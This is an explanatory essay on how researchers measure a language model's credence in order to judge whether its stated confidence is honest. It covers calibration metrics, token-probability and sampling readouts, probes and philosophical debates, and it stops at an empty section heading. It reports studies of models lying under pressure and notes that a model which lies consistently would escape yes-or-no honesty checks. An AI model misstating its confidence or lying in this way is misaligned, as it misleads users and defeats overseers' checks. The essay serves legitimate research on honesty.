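# Measuring a language model's credence to judge whether its stated confidence is honest

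## What is compared when a model's stated confidence is checked against its credence?

When a user asks a language model who directed *Fight Club*, it may answer "David Fincher" and, if asked how sure it is, add "90%". That figure is the model's stated confidence, a term that also covers words such as "fairly sure". Researchers can check such figures by gathering many answers to which the model attached 90% and counting how many are right. They can also check whether 90% matches the model's actual confidence, which requires measuring that confidence separately from the figure it gave.

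In philosophy, a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe credences as mental states that, together with a person's preferences, explain what the person does. An older definition is based on betting, and Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, traces it to a 1926 essay by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Roughly, a person has credence 0.9 in a claim if they would pay up to 90 pence, but no more, for a ticket worth £1 if the claim is true. Williamson has reservations about this definition because someone who refuses to bet for religious reasons still has credences.

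He also separates credence from outright belief. His character Lottie holds one ticket in a fair lottery of 10,000 and bets on a 0.9999 chance that it will lose, but she does not believe that it will lose. When the ticket wins, she has made no mistake. So the usual test of honesty, whether a speaker believes what she says, does not apply directly to degrees of confidence, where one has to compare two numbers, the stated confidence and the credence. Whether language models have credences is disputed, but one can define the comparison by assuming that they do.

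### Two standards for one number

A stated confidence is honest by the belief-relative standard if it matches the speaker's credence, and good by the world-relative standard if it matches how often the speaker is right. For a large batch of questions on which a model holds the same credence and states the same confidence, the first standard compares the stated confidence with that credence, and the second compares it with the share of the questions the model answers correctly.

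| Credence | Stated confidence | Share of answers right | Belief-relative verdict | World-relative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Honest | Miscalibrated, 0.3 too high |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Unfaithful, 0.3 too low | Calibrated |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Honest | Calibrated |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Unfaithful, 0.1 too high | Miscalibrated, 0.3 too high |

If a model has a credence of 0.9, states 0.9 and is right 60% of the time, it reports its credence accurately, but users will trust it too much because the credence itself is too high. The gap between credence and success rate is the credence error. If the model states 0.6 on the same questions, users get a good guide to how often it is right, but the model has misreported its credence. The gap between statement and credence is the reporting error, which here cancels the credence error because the two have opposite signs. In the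 bottom row, where all three numbers differ, the credence is too high and the stated confidence is higher still.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) describes another case, in which a model's internal probabilities match its success rate but it writes as if it were nearly certain of everything. Its stated confidence fails both standards because it matches neither those probabilities nor the success rate, and the user never sees the well-calibrated probabilities.

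In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) drew the distinction for plain statements. They called a system honest if it states only what it believes and truthful if it states only, or almost only, what is true. They recommended basing rules on truthfulness, partly because an evaluator can check a statement against the world without settling what it means for an AI system to believe something. They also worried that a rule enforcing honesty alone would favour systems that come to believe whatever falsehoods are advantageous to state.

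Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked 30 models factual questions, first neutrally and then under pressure to lie, and counted a lie whenever the pressured answer contradicted the neutral one. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 and the benchmark treats beliefs as all-or-nothing, so the result does not transfer directly to numerical confidence, but it is good evidence that a model can become more accurate without becoming more honest.

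The vocabulary in this literature is not settled. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), "honesty" means that a model's confidence matches the correctness of its answers, so confidence is checked against the facts. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic uses "calibrated" for two requirements, that Claude's uncertainty fit the evidence and that Claude convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" for the match between expressed and internal confidence and distinguishes it from ordinary calibration.

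The world-relative standard could be enough for a user who only wants to know how far to trust an answer, but not for a developer who wants to repair a model. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may give heavy weight to not bothering the patient, and these faults need different fixes. A reported probability helps to distinguish them only if it reflects whatever governs the agent's decisions.

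### Where the answer and the number come from

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then draws one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. After "Who directed Fight Club?", it may draw "David" and then "Fincher". A stated confidence such as "90%" is drawn the same way, so another run might produce "80%".

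A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the lists using the surrounding tokens. These intermediate numbers, called activations, do not appear in the output, but researchers who run a model on their own machines can record them.

The layers' computations depend on adjustable parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over a vast quantity of internet text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant through post-training, for instance by training it on example answers or rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.

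Post-training can change the confidence a model states without ensuring that it matches the model's credence. Yamin and colleagues name fine-tuning and preference optimization, both forms of post-training, as possible causes of systematically distorted probabilities. In an early experiment, described in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to attach a confidence to its answers to arithmetic problems. The training target for each answer was GPT-3's success rate on that whole type of problem, rather than anything specific to the question. They pointed out that GPT-3 might therefore state low confidence in "10 × 10 = 100", because it got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

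The trained model stayed moderately calibrated on new kinds of problems. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it did not share. They thought this was unlikely for a model that did well on diverse questions. That is a reasonable guess, but they could not test it because they had no separate measure of credence.

### Calibration, and what it leaves out

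A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. For a model's answers the condition is that, for every confidence level p,

Pr(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

No finite test can check every level, so researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|,

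where bin b holds n_b of the N answers, acc_b is the share of them that are right and conf_b is their average confidence. Zero is the best score. The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is again better. A right answer with a confidence of 0.5 contributes 0.25.

Both differ from discrimination, which is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

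Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. If it gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, all ten fall in one bin where average confidence equals the success rate, so ECE is zero. AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie, and the confidences don't help a user identify the four wrong answers. The Brier score is 0.24. If the model instead gives the six right answers 0.8 and the four wrong ones 0.5, ECE rises to 0.32, because the model is underconfident where it is right and overconfident where it is wrong. But AUROC rises to 1, and the Brier score improves to 0.124.

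A standard decomposition shows why the Brier score moves the other way from ECE:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the squared calibration error, resolution is how much success rates differ between confidence levels, and uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers. In that order, the terms give 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 for the flat 0.6 and 0.124 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.124 for the sorted answers.

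*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports something close to the flat case in practice. On 842 questions, of which small Qwen2.5 models got 28% right, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among repeated samples (0.033 against 0.068). But sampling agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). After recalibration, the stated confidences mostly stayed near the overall success rate, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set they never rose above 0.5.

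Stated confidence sometimes separates right answers from wrong ones well. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, well above the 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. Each AUROC is based on very few wrong answers, nine for the first model and eight for the second.

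None of these measures takes the model's credence into account. A model that has a credence of 0.9 but states 0.6 gets a perfect ECE if it is right 60% of the time.

### Four candidates for the missing number

A readout is any procedure that yields a number offered as the model's credence. Four kinds are in use:

- Token probability: the researcher shows the model a claim, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability that the model assigns to "True" as its next token.
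- Answer frequency: the researcher puts the same question many times and takes the share of samples that agree in meaning, so that "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 samples gives 0.95.
- Probe: the researcher trains a simple, usually linear, model to predict some quantity, such as whether an answer is right, from the language model's activations.
- Choice-based credence: the researcher infers a credence from the model's bets, decisions or abstentions.

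Ghosh and colleagues used a rule of the last kind, which gave one point for a right answer, deducted two for a wrong one and gave nothing for a pass. A model that maximises its expected points will answer only if its credence in its answer is above two thirds.

A label such as "token probabilities" covers many procedures. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) opens a fresh chat, asks whether the model's earlier answer is correct, reads the probabilities of the two option letters, and averages over both orders of the options. It treats the result as a probability of being correct only after recalibrating it on questions with known answers. Recalibration fits the number to how often the model is right. If the model's credence was too high or too low and the raw number reflected that, recalibration may remove this error along with any errors in the measurement.

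The belief-relative standard has an empty place in it until an evaluator accepts one of these readouts, or some combination of them. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, made the comparison explicit. For a response with a single claim, their score is

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim based on its wording alone. To measure confidence, the researchers drew 20 more answers from the model and took the share that did not contradict the claim, but they noted that other measures could be used instead. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same formula to the separate steps of a model's reasoning and calls the confidence term an "estimator-dependent proxy", a stand-in whose value depends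 on how it is estimated.

Whether a model's stated confidence is judged honest can depend on how its credence is measured. Suppose a model states 0.9, gives the same answer in 18 of 20 samples, and assigns 0.6 to "True" when asked about that answer. Its faithfulness is 1 if credence is measured by answer frequency, but 0.7 if it is measured by token probability, because the model has then overstated its credence by 0.3. If the model also declines to answer under the rule that makes answering worthwhile above two thirds, its choice agrees with the token probability, but that alone does not show which measure gives its credence.

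Picking the readout that best predicts which answers are right can select a poor measure of credence, because the credence itself may be miscalibrated. If a model has a credence of 0.9 in its answers to questions that it gets right 60% of the time, a readout of 0.6 would be better calibrated than the credence but would measure it incorrectly. Choosing readouts this way would again judge the model's stated confidence by how often it is right, rather than by its credence.

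The stated number also cannot be used as the measure of the credence. Keeling and Street list asking the model among the standard techniques for measuring credences, but an evaluator who took each reply as the credence would always find a reporting error of zero, because they would be comparing the reply with itself. Using the average of many replies would catch only the replies that differ from the model's usual figure.

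*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem for outright beliefs by defining a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie.

Judging whether a stated degree of confidence is honest requires stipulating a numerical measure of the model's credence, and the choice of measure can change the verdict. In four of the nine errors Meyer and colleagues report for one model, all three further samples gave the same wrong answer. If credence is defined as answer frequency, a statement of near certainty about those answers would be honest. If it is defined by a different readout, and that readout was 0.5, the same statement would be a large exaggeration.

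## Do language models have credences that could be measured?

A readout returns a number whether or not the model has a credence. An answer frequency of 0.95 describes a batch of samples and would be the same if the model had no degrees of belief. Keeling and Street argue that when researchers say a model is 75% confident of something, they generally mean it literally. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have such credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models do have credences, current techniques may not track them, so researchers' attributions could be generally false.

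If researchers mean these attributions of confidence literally, they can't easily avoid the dispute. They attribute confidence in claims about the world, so "75% confident" can't just be shorthand for a token probability, which applies only to claims about which token comes next. Keeling and Street also argue against treating the number as just a useful signal, tuned to match the model's success rate, with no credence behind it. They answer that the people who develop these techniques usually say they want honest systems. Lin, Hilton and Evans worry that a model might merely imitate a calibrated person, and that worry makes little sense unless the model has some confidence of its own to misreport.

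Keeling and Street set aside models' self-reports, because a system trained to mimic human language would produce phrases like "I'm fairly sure" whether or not it had credences. They look instead at abilities that credences might explain. For example, a model can move through a simulated space by text commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are, though statistical patterns in language might explain the ability instead. Probes provide some further evidence, since they can predict better than chance from a model's activations whether a statement is true. But a probe would also succeed if the activations encoded desires that happened to correlate with the truth, and a model could mark statements as true or false without assigning them any degree of confidence.

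Their doubts about measurement are based on the details of each technique. For example, a user can make a model's answers more uniform by changing a sampling setting, which presumably doesn't change any credence the model has. They also find no satisfactory rule for converting token probabilities into credences in propositions.

### Inner states and patterns of choice

What counts as evidence for a credence depends on what a credence is. Mentalists hold that it is a psychologically real state that helps to cause behaviour. Behaviourists, whose view is common in microeconomics, treat it as a construct that an observer derives from the agent's choices. Their main support is a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. An agent chooses between acts whose outcomes depend on an unknown state of the world, and the expected utility of an act is

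EU(act) = Σ c(s) × u(outcome of the act in state s),

where the sum runs over the possible states s, c is the credence and u the utility. Savage proved that if the agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, one can represent the agent as maximising this quantity with exactly one credence function c. One of the axioms is transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. For a behaviourist, c is the agent's credence and there is no further inner fact to discover.

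A mentalist will therefore start with probes, ideally combined with experiments that test whether altering the activations changes the model's behaviour. On this view, token probabilities and answer frequencies are at best indirect evidence of the credence. A behaviourist will look at many bets and decisions, because a single accepted bet is compatible with many combinations of credence and utility.

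Keeling and Street argue that researchers on language models are mentalists in practice. These researchers cite stated confidences and answer frequencies as evidence, whereas a behaviourist would cite consistent choices. They also expect credences to reveal something about how the model processes a question. Keeling and Street add that researchers have in mind the same kind of state that people have, not merely a similar one (a "schmedence"). This requires that the same mental state can exist in both neurons and computer hardware. The simplest way to allow this is to define the state by what it does in the system.

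Interpretationism requires less for belief than mentalism does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a version by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it is rational and has them. This view requires no particular inner mechanism, and it tolerates some inconsistency because the predictions only have to be good enough. A latent credence, a single number inferred from many responses to the same case, is the readout that suits it best. Smolin and Wilder found that such a number predicted the other responses of the most capable models well and those of weaker models much less well. An interpretationist can take that as fairly direct evidence of belief. A mentalist would still want to know what inside the model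 produces these responses, and Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

### The sceptics' case

Some researchers think the question rests on a confusion. Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", which stitches together sequences of words according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan (2022) argued that a bare language model only predicts sequences and does not make judgements. It may contain knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda is a figure of speech.

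Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this argument against belief confuses what a system is for with how it works. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, tracking what is true may help a model predict the next token. They don't conclude that models have beliefs, because accurate beliefs are of little use in some environments, so whether training produces them is largely an empirical question. I find no gap in their reply, but it only removes an argument that belief is impossible.

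A milder form of scepticism treats language models as cultural technologies, like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on information that people have created. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) partly defend this view by showing how even new text could inherit its meaning from text written by people. But they also raise a problem for the view, which is that models sometimes seem to refer to things in new ways. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each of several philosophical theories of what it takes to represent the world. Even if they are right, this would not show that a model believes claims to particular degrees, such as 0.7.

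### Four conditions for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for when it is useful to call a representation inside a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they doubt that behaviour is enough to identify its beliefs. An experimenter can pay a person for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. However, researchers can inspect and edit a model's activations far more freely than a person's brain.

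Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about claims where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. Otherwise, the model's beliefs could not help explain its success. Probes trained by contrast-consistent search can fail this requirement. The method trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, without labels for which is true, and rewards outputs that add up to 1 and stay away from 0.5. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model from 2023, the probes closely met both conditions but were right only 50 to 57% of the time, where 50% was the lowest possible score. Most had learned to detect negation. At the model's last layer, the outputs averaged 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one.

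Coherence requires that the numbers for a claim and its negation sum to 1, that rewording a claim not change the result, and that the method also work on compound statements. Levinstein and Herrmann trained another set of probes on statements labelled true or false. These classified 81 to 83% of scientific facts correctly, but only 37 to 41% of negated ones, which is worse than guessing. The probes must often have labelled a statement and its negation the same way. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the original facts, raised accuracy on the negated scientific facts to only 53 to 60%.

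Uniformity means that one way of decoding the representation works across subjects. A linear probe reads a single direction in the space of activations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities, so a probe fitted to the first kind may misread the second. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity and expect better decoding methods to help. A model could track the truth in different ways for different subjects, but researchers would then not know where to look for its belief about a new subject.

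The condition of use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own predictions. A probe trained to predict the truth can similarly turn information in the model's activations into a probability that doesn't affect what the model does. Researchers can test for this by altering the activations along the supposed truth direction and checking whether the model's answers change.

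Choosing a readout by how often it is right would be a mistake, so Herrmann and Levinstein test accuracy only on settled facts that the model should know, and then apply the method to other claims. But a good model's credences on settled facts should be near 0 or 1, so the test reveals little about whether a readout of 0.6 reflects a credence of 0.6. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier suggested a way to train a probe on intermediate values. The researcher describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, and trains the probe to give 0.4 for "The ball drawn is purple". This would set the scale for stated chances, but a model might represent those differently from its doubts about history or medicine.

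### Probabilities that do not add up

Suppose a readout gives 0.8 for a claim and 0.4 for its negation. The model's credence in the claim could be 0.8, or it could be 0.6 (1 minus 0.4). A stated confidence of 80% would be honest on the first reading and 20 percentage points too high on the second. An agent that bet by these numbers would also pay 80 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the claim is true and 40 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it is false. It would spend £1.20 and always get back £1.

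Incoherent betting undermines a behaviourist's case for attributing credences to a model, because Savage's theorem guarantees a credence function only for preferences that satisfy its axioms. It also weakens an interpretationist's assumption that the model is rational. A mentalist can allow that the model has an incoherent inner state, but would have trouble saying what degree of belief that state is.

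Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, prove that one kind of incoherence is unavoidable if the probabilities of strings of text stand in for degrees of belief. Let μ(x) be the probability that the model assigns to string x. The probabilities of all strings of a given length sum to 1, so for a sentence φ and its negation ¬φ,

μ(φ) + μ(¬φ) = 1 − Σ μ(x),

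where the sum on the right runs over all the other strings. If any of those has a probability above zero, the sentence and its negation sum to less than 1. Logical truths cause similar trouble. Each should have probability 1, but a distribution over strings can give that to only one of them.

The proof is sound, but it is about strings, and a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, which many strings can express. A model may give a sentence a low probability only because it would have worded the proposition differently. So the incoherence may come from the way credences are read from string probabilities rather than from whatever the model believes. But rescaling two probabilities to make them sum to 1 may also hide a real inconsistency in the model.

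The usual reply is that people are incoherent too. Smolin and Wilder point out that people turn vague beliefs into precise numbers imperfectly, and that the numbers depend on how the question is asked and don't obey the probability axioms. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same comparison and conclude that beliefs need only be coherent enough for the notion to be useful. This is a fair defence of attributing credences at all, but it does less to support a verdict on honesty, because a readout that varies between 0.6 and 0.8 cannot show that a stated 80% is an exaggeration.

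### Whose credence is it?

A credence must also belong to something. One candidate is the model as its developer released it, defined by its weights (the parameters fixed in training). Another is a single running instance, which consists of the weights and the text in its context, including any reasoning it has written so far. A third is a persona, the character a model adopts, such as a helpful assistant or a role a user assigns.

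A model's weights store what it learned in training and stay the same between conversations. But the model also picks up information from its context and loses it when the conversation ends, so two instances can differ about the same claim. They can diverge even after identical prompts, because the software samples each token of their reasoning at random. Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation in the probabilities that two models stated for the same case was associated with the preceding reasoning text. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity close to the instance and tied to the memory of a conversation. He credits this entity with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

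How credence should be measured depends on whether it belongs to the model's weights or to a single instance. Suppose a model reasons about a diagnosis in two separate runs and reaches a credence of 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other. If the first instance states 80%, it reports its own credence correctly. An evaluator who averages many fresh runs might get 0.6 and conclude that the model exaggerated by 0.2. Answer frequencies over fresh samples are therefore suited to measuring the weights' credence given the question. To measure an instance's credence, the evaluator has to keep that instance's reasoning in context and measure from there.

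Personas raise a different difficulty. If a user asks a model to play a believer in a flat earth and it says it is 99% sure the earth is flat, that number may suit the character. Whether the answer is dishonest depends on whether anyone should take it as the model's own view. The assistant that most users meet is also a character, shaped by post-training, so an evaluator can't assume that its credences are those of the weights.

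### Honesty without credence

If language models have no credences, a model cannot exaggerate its credence by 0.3. Its reporting error would be undefined rather than zero, and its stated confidence would be neither honest nor dishonest by the belief-relative standard. The world-relative standard would still apply because it does not refer to credence. An evaluator could also still compare stated confidence with a readout. A large gap might be a useful warning sign, but it would show only that two signals from the same system disagree.

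Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe and connects what people can learn from it with what they learn from scientific instruments. A fuel gauge that shows full when the tank is half empty misleads the driver without lying, and the remedy is to recalibrate it.

An intermediate possibility is that a model might represent claims as true or false without assigning them degrees of confidence. It could lie by asserting something it represents as false, and a test that compares its answers with and without pressure could detect the lie. But if it stated 90% confidence, there would be no internal credence to compare with that figure, and only its record of right and wrong answers could show whether the figure was well calibrated.

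## Can credence be read from token probabilities or answer frequencies?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software samples the model's answers from those probabilities. If the whole answer is one token and "Yes" has a probability of 0.55, about 55% of a large batch of samples will be "Yes". For one-token answers, an evaluator can therefore read the probability directly or, if it isn't visible, estimate it by asking the same question many times. Both methods give the probability of a piece of text rather than a credence in a proposition.

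### From tokens to propositions

Keeling and Street call a rule for inferring a model's credence from its token probabilities a "bridge principle", and they examine three. Suppose a user asks "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and the model's next-token probabilities are 0.55 for "Yes", 0.15 for "yes", 0.20 for "No", 0.06 for "probably" and 0.04 for irrelevant tokens such as "triangle".

| Bridge principle | Calculation | Credence that Fincher directed it |
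|---|---|---|
| Simple: the probability of "Yes" | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Additive: the total for all affirmative tokens | 0.55 + 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Normalised: affirmative tokens as a share of affirmative and negative ones | 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20) | 0.78 |

The simple principle doesn't count "yes", which affirms the claim just as "Yes" does. If some probability moved from "Yes" to "yes", the model would count as less sure that Fincher directed the film. The additive principle fixes this, but it gives the model a credence of 0.70 that Fincher directed the film and 0.20 that he did not. These add up to only 0.90, because the rest of the probability goes to "probably" and to tokens like "triangle".

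The normalised principle leaves those tokens out. This is reasonable for "triangle", which expresses no attitude to the claim, but "probably" does express one. Keeling and Street argue that if a rule counts "Yes" and "No" because of what they mean, it has to count "probably" for the same reason. That would require combining the probability that the model says "probably" with the degree of confidence the word conveys, and they see no obvious way to do this.

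Omitting "probably" hardly matters in this example, because counting it as a full yes gives 0.79 and counting it as a no gives 0.73. It matters much more for a model that usually hedges. If the probabilities were 0.09 for "Yes", 0.01 for "No" and 0.90 for "probably", the normalised principle would assign a credence of 0.90 based on only a tenth of the model's probability.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a version of the same formula, which they base on what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and define its credence in p as

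cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

where as(p) is the total probability of all replies that assent, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", and ds(p) is the total for all replies that dissent. Since listing every such reply is hard, they suggest using only "yes" and "no" as an approximation. If the evaluator also ignores the lower-case spelling in the *Fight Club* example, this gives 0.55 / 0.75, or 0.73.

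Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave hedged replies out of their definition of credence. They want to be able to ask whether a phrase like "I am quite sure" fits the model's credence, and a definition that already included such phrases would partly settle the answer. For anyone testing honesty, this is a good reply to Keeling and Street, because the belief-relative standard needs a credence that does not depend on the words the model uses to express it. But it doesn't help with a model that says "probably" nine times out of ten, because its credence would still be based on the remaining tenth of its replies.

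A more serious limit is that the definition covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call "revealed belief". They say it will not work for a model that has learned to lie. If such a model answers "yes" to a claim it represents as false, the formula gives it a high credence in the claim, and a stated confidence of 95% would pass as honest. The method can show that a model's stated confidence doesn't fit its yes-or-no answers, but it can't detect a lie that the model tells in both.

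### P(True)

For open questions, evaluators often let the model answer first, then show it the question and its own answer and ask whether the answer is true. The probability it assigns to "true" is called P(True), a method that dates to 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues. The method turns an answer of any length into a single claim that the model can affirm or deny. The difficulties with synonyms and hedges remain, and the model can also see that the answer is its own.

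Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured how much P(True) changes when an answer appears to be the model's own. They tested six openly available models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines. For each question, they presented each of the four options separately as a proposed answer, either in the model's turn of the conversation or in the user's. P(True) was 0.158 higher on average when the answer was in the model's turn. The difference ranged from 0.07 for the larger Qwen3 model to 0.31 for the smaller Gemma 3 model.

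A gap of 0.158 is enough to change a verdict on honesty. If P(True) is 0.90 when the answer is in the model's turn and 0.74 when it is in the user's, a stated confidence of 90% matches the first value but exceeds the second by 16 percentage points. A speaker might reasonably treat having given an answer as some evidence for it, since she presumably had a reason. In this experiment, however, the researchers supplied the answers, and three of every four were wrong. ECE was also lower, by 0.098 on average, when the answer was in the user's turn. That is a reason to use the user's turn for predicting which answers are right, but it doesn't show which value is closer to the model's credence.

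Developers who use token probabilities in practice also choose how to turn them into a score. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds up the probabilities of tokens meaning "True", does the same for tokens meaning "False", and takes the difference as the model's certainty. But the system sets the certainty to 1 whenever the two most probable tokens point to the same verdict. In the *Fight Club* example, with "Yes" and "No" as the verdicts, the certainty is 0.50. Moving 0.03 from "No" to "yes" would make "yes" the second most probable token, and the certainty would jump to 1. This may do little harm when the score is used to decide when to look something up, but it makes the score unusable as a measure of credence.

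### Temperature and sampling settings

Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a score for each token, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = e^(x_k / T) / Σ e^(x_i / T),

where x_k is the logit of token k, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that the user can often choose. A low temperature widens the differences between tokens and a high one flattens them. With only two tokens and a logit gap of 2, the more probable token gets 0.88 at T = 1, 0.98 at T = 0.5 and 0.62 at T = 4.1. As T approaches zero, the software picks that token every time.

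Users can also change the answer frequency without changing the model by restricting which tokens the software draws from. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds p. In the *Fight Club* example, setting p to 0.5 leaves only "Yes", so the frequency of "Yes" is 1. Setting p to 0.6 keeps "No" as well, and the frequency of "Yes" falls to 0.73.

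Keeling and Street suggest that one combination of settings is not arbitrary. Developers typically train models at T = 1, and top-p sampling with p = 1 excludes no tokens, so together these settings reproduce the probabilities the model learned. This is a sound reason to discount frequencies collected at other settings. A model that gives an answer 88% of the time at T = 1 will give it about 98% of the time at T = 0.5, which would make a stated confidence of 88% seem 10 points too low. But the argument only identifies which distribution belongs to the model, and Keeling and Street acknowledge that they have no positive reason to think this distribution reveals the model's credences.

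### Rewording and long answers

"Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" mean the same thing, but a model may assign different probabilities to "Yes" in the two cases. If a bridge principle relies on one of these prompts rather than the other, that choice is arbitrary.

Rewording a prompt can shift probability between phrases with the same meaning or between different answers. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) illustrates both effects with a medical example. One prompt might give "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while an equivalent prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but if the phrases mean the same thing, the total for urgent care is 0.60 both times. Adding up the probabilities of synonyms corrects for this kind of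 shift, but not for a shift from urgent care to routine care.

Dixon tested for the second kind of change by giving two small OpenAI models 24 scenarios and a fixed set of response codes. When he paraphrased the prompts, the results stayed within a preset margin in 94% of cases for one model and in all cases for the other. When he moved the evidence from after the definitions of the possible answers to before them, these shares fell to 71% and 81%. The test is small, and fixed codes leave a model less room to vary than ordinary conversation does, but it shows that reordering a prompt can change the results more than rewording it. An evaluator could average over many prompts to get one number, but that number would depend on which prompts the evaluator included. Keeling and Street point out that such a method would need its own justification.

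In a related experiment, Dixon used scenarios in which the evidence determined the correct probabilities. He compared how spread out the models' raw response probabilities were with how spread out they should have been, and found almost no correlation (−0.001). The correlation rose to 0.74 when he converted the raw probabilities using a formula fitted on other scenarios with known answers. The raw result could mean that token probabilities are a poor guide to the models' credences, or that the credences did not fit the evidence. The conversion doesn't show which, because it is designed to recover the probabilities the evidence supports, and Dixon says he doesn't claim access to a model's "true belief".

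Credence is also harder to read from token probabilities when answers are long. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If an answer has 50 tokens and each has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.000014. Most of the remaining probability may belong to other wordings of the same content. To get the probability of the content, one would have to add up the probabilities of all these wordings, and there are infinitely many.

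### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

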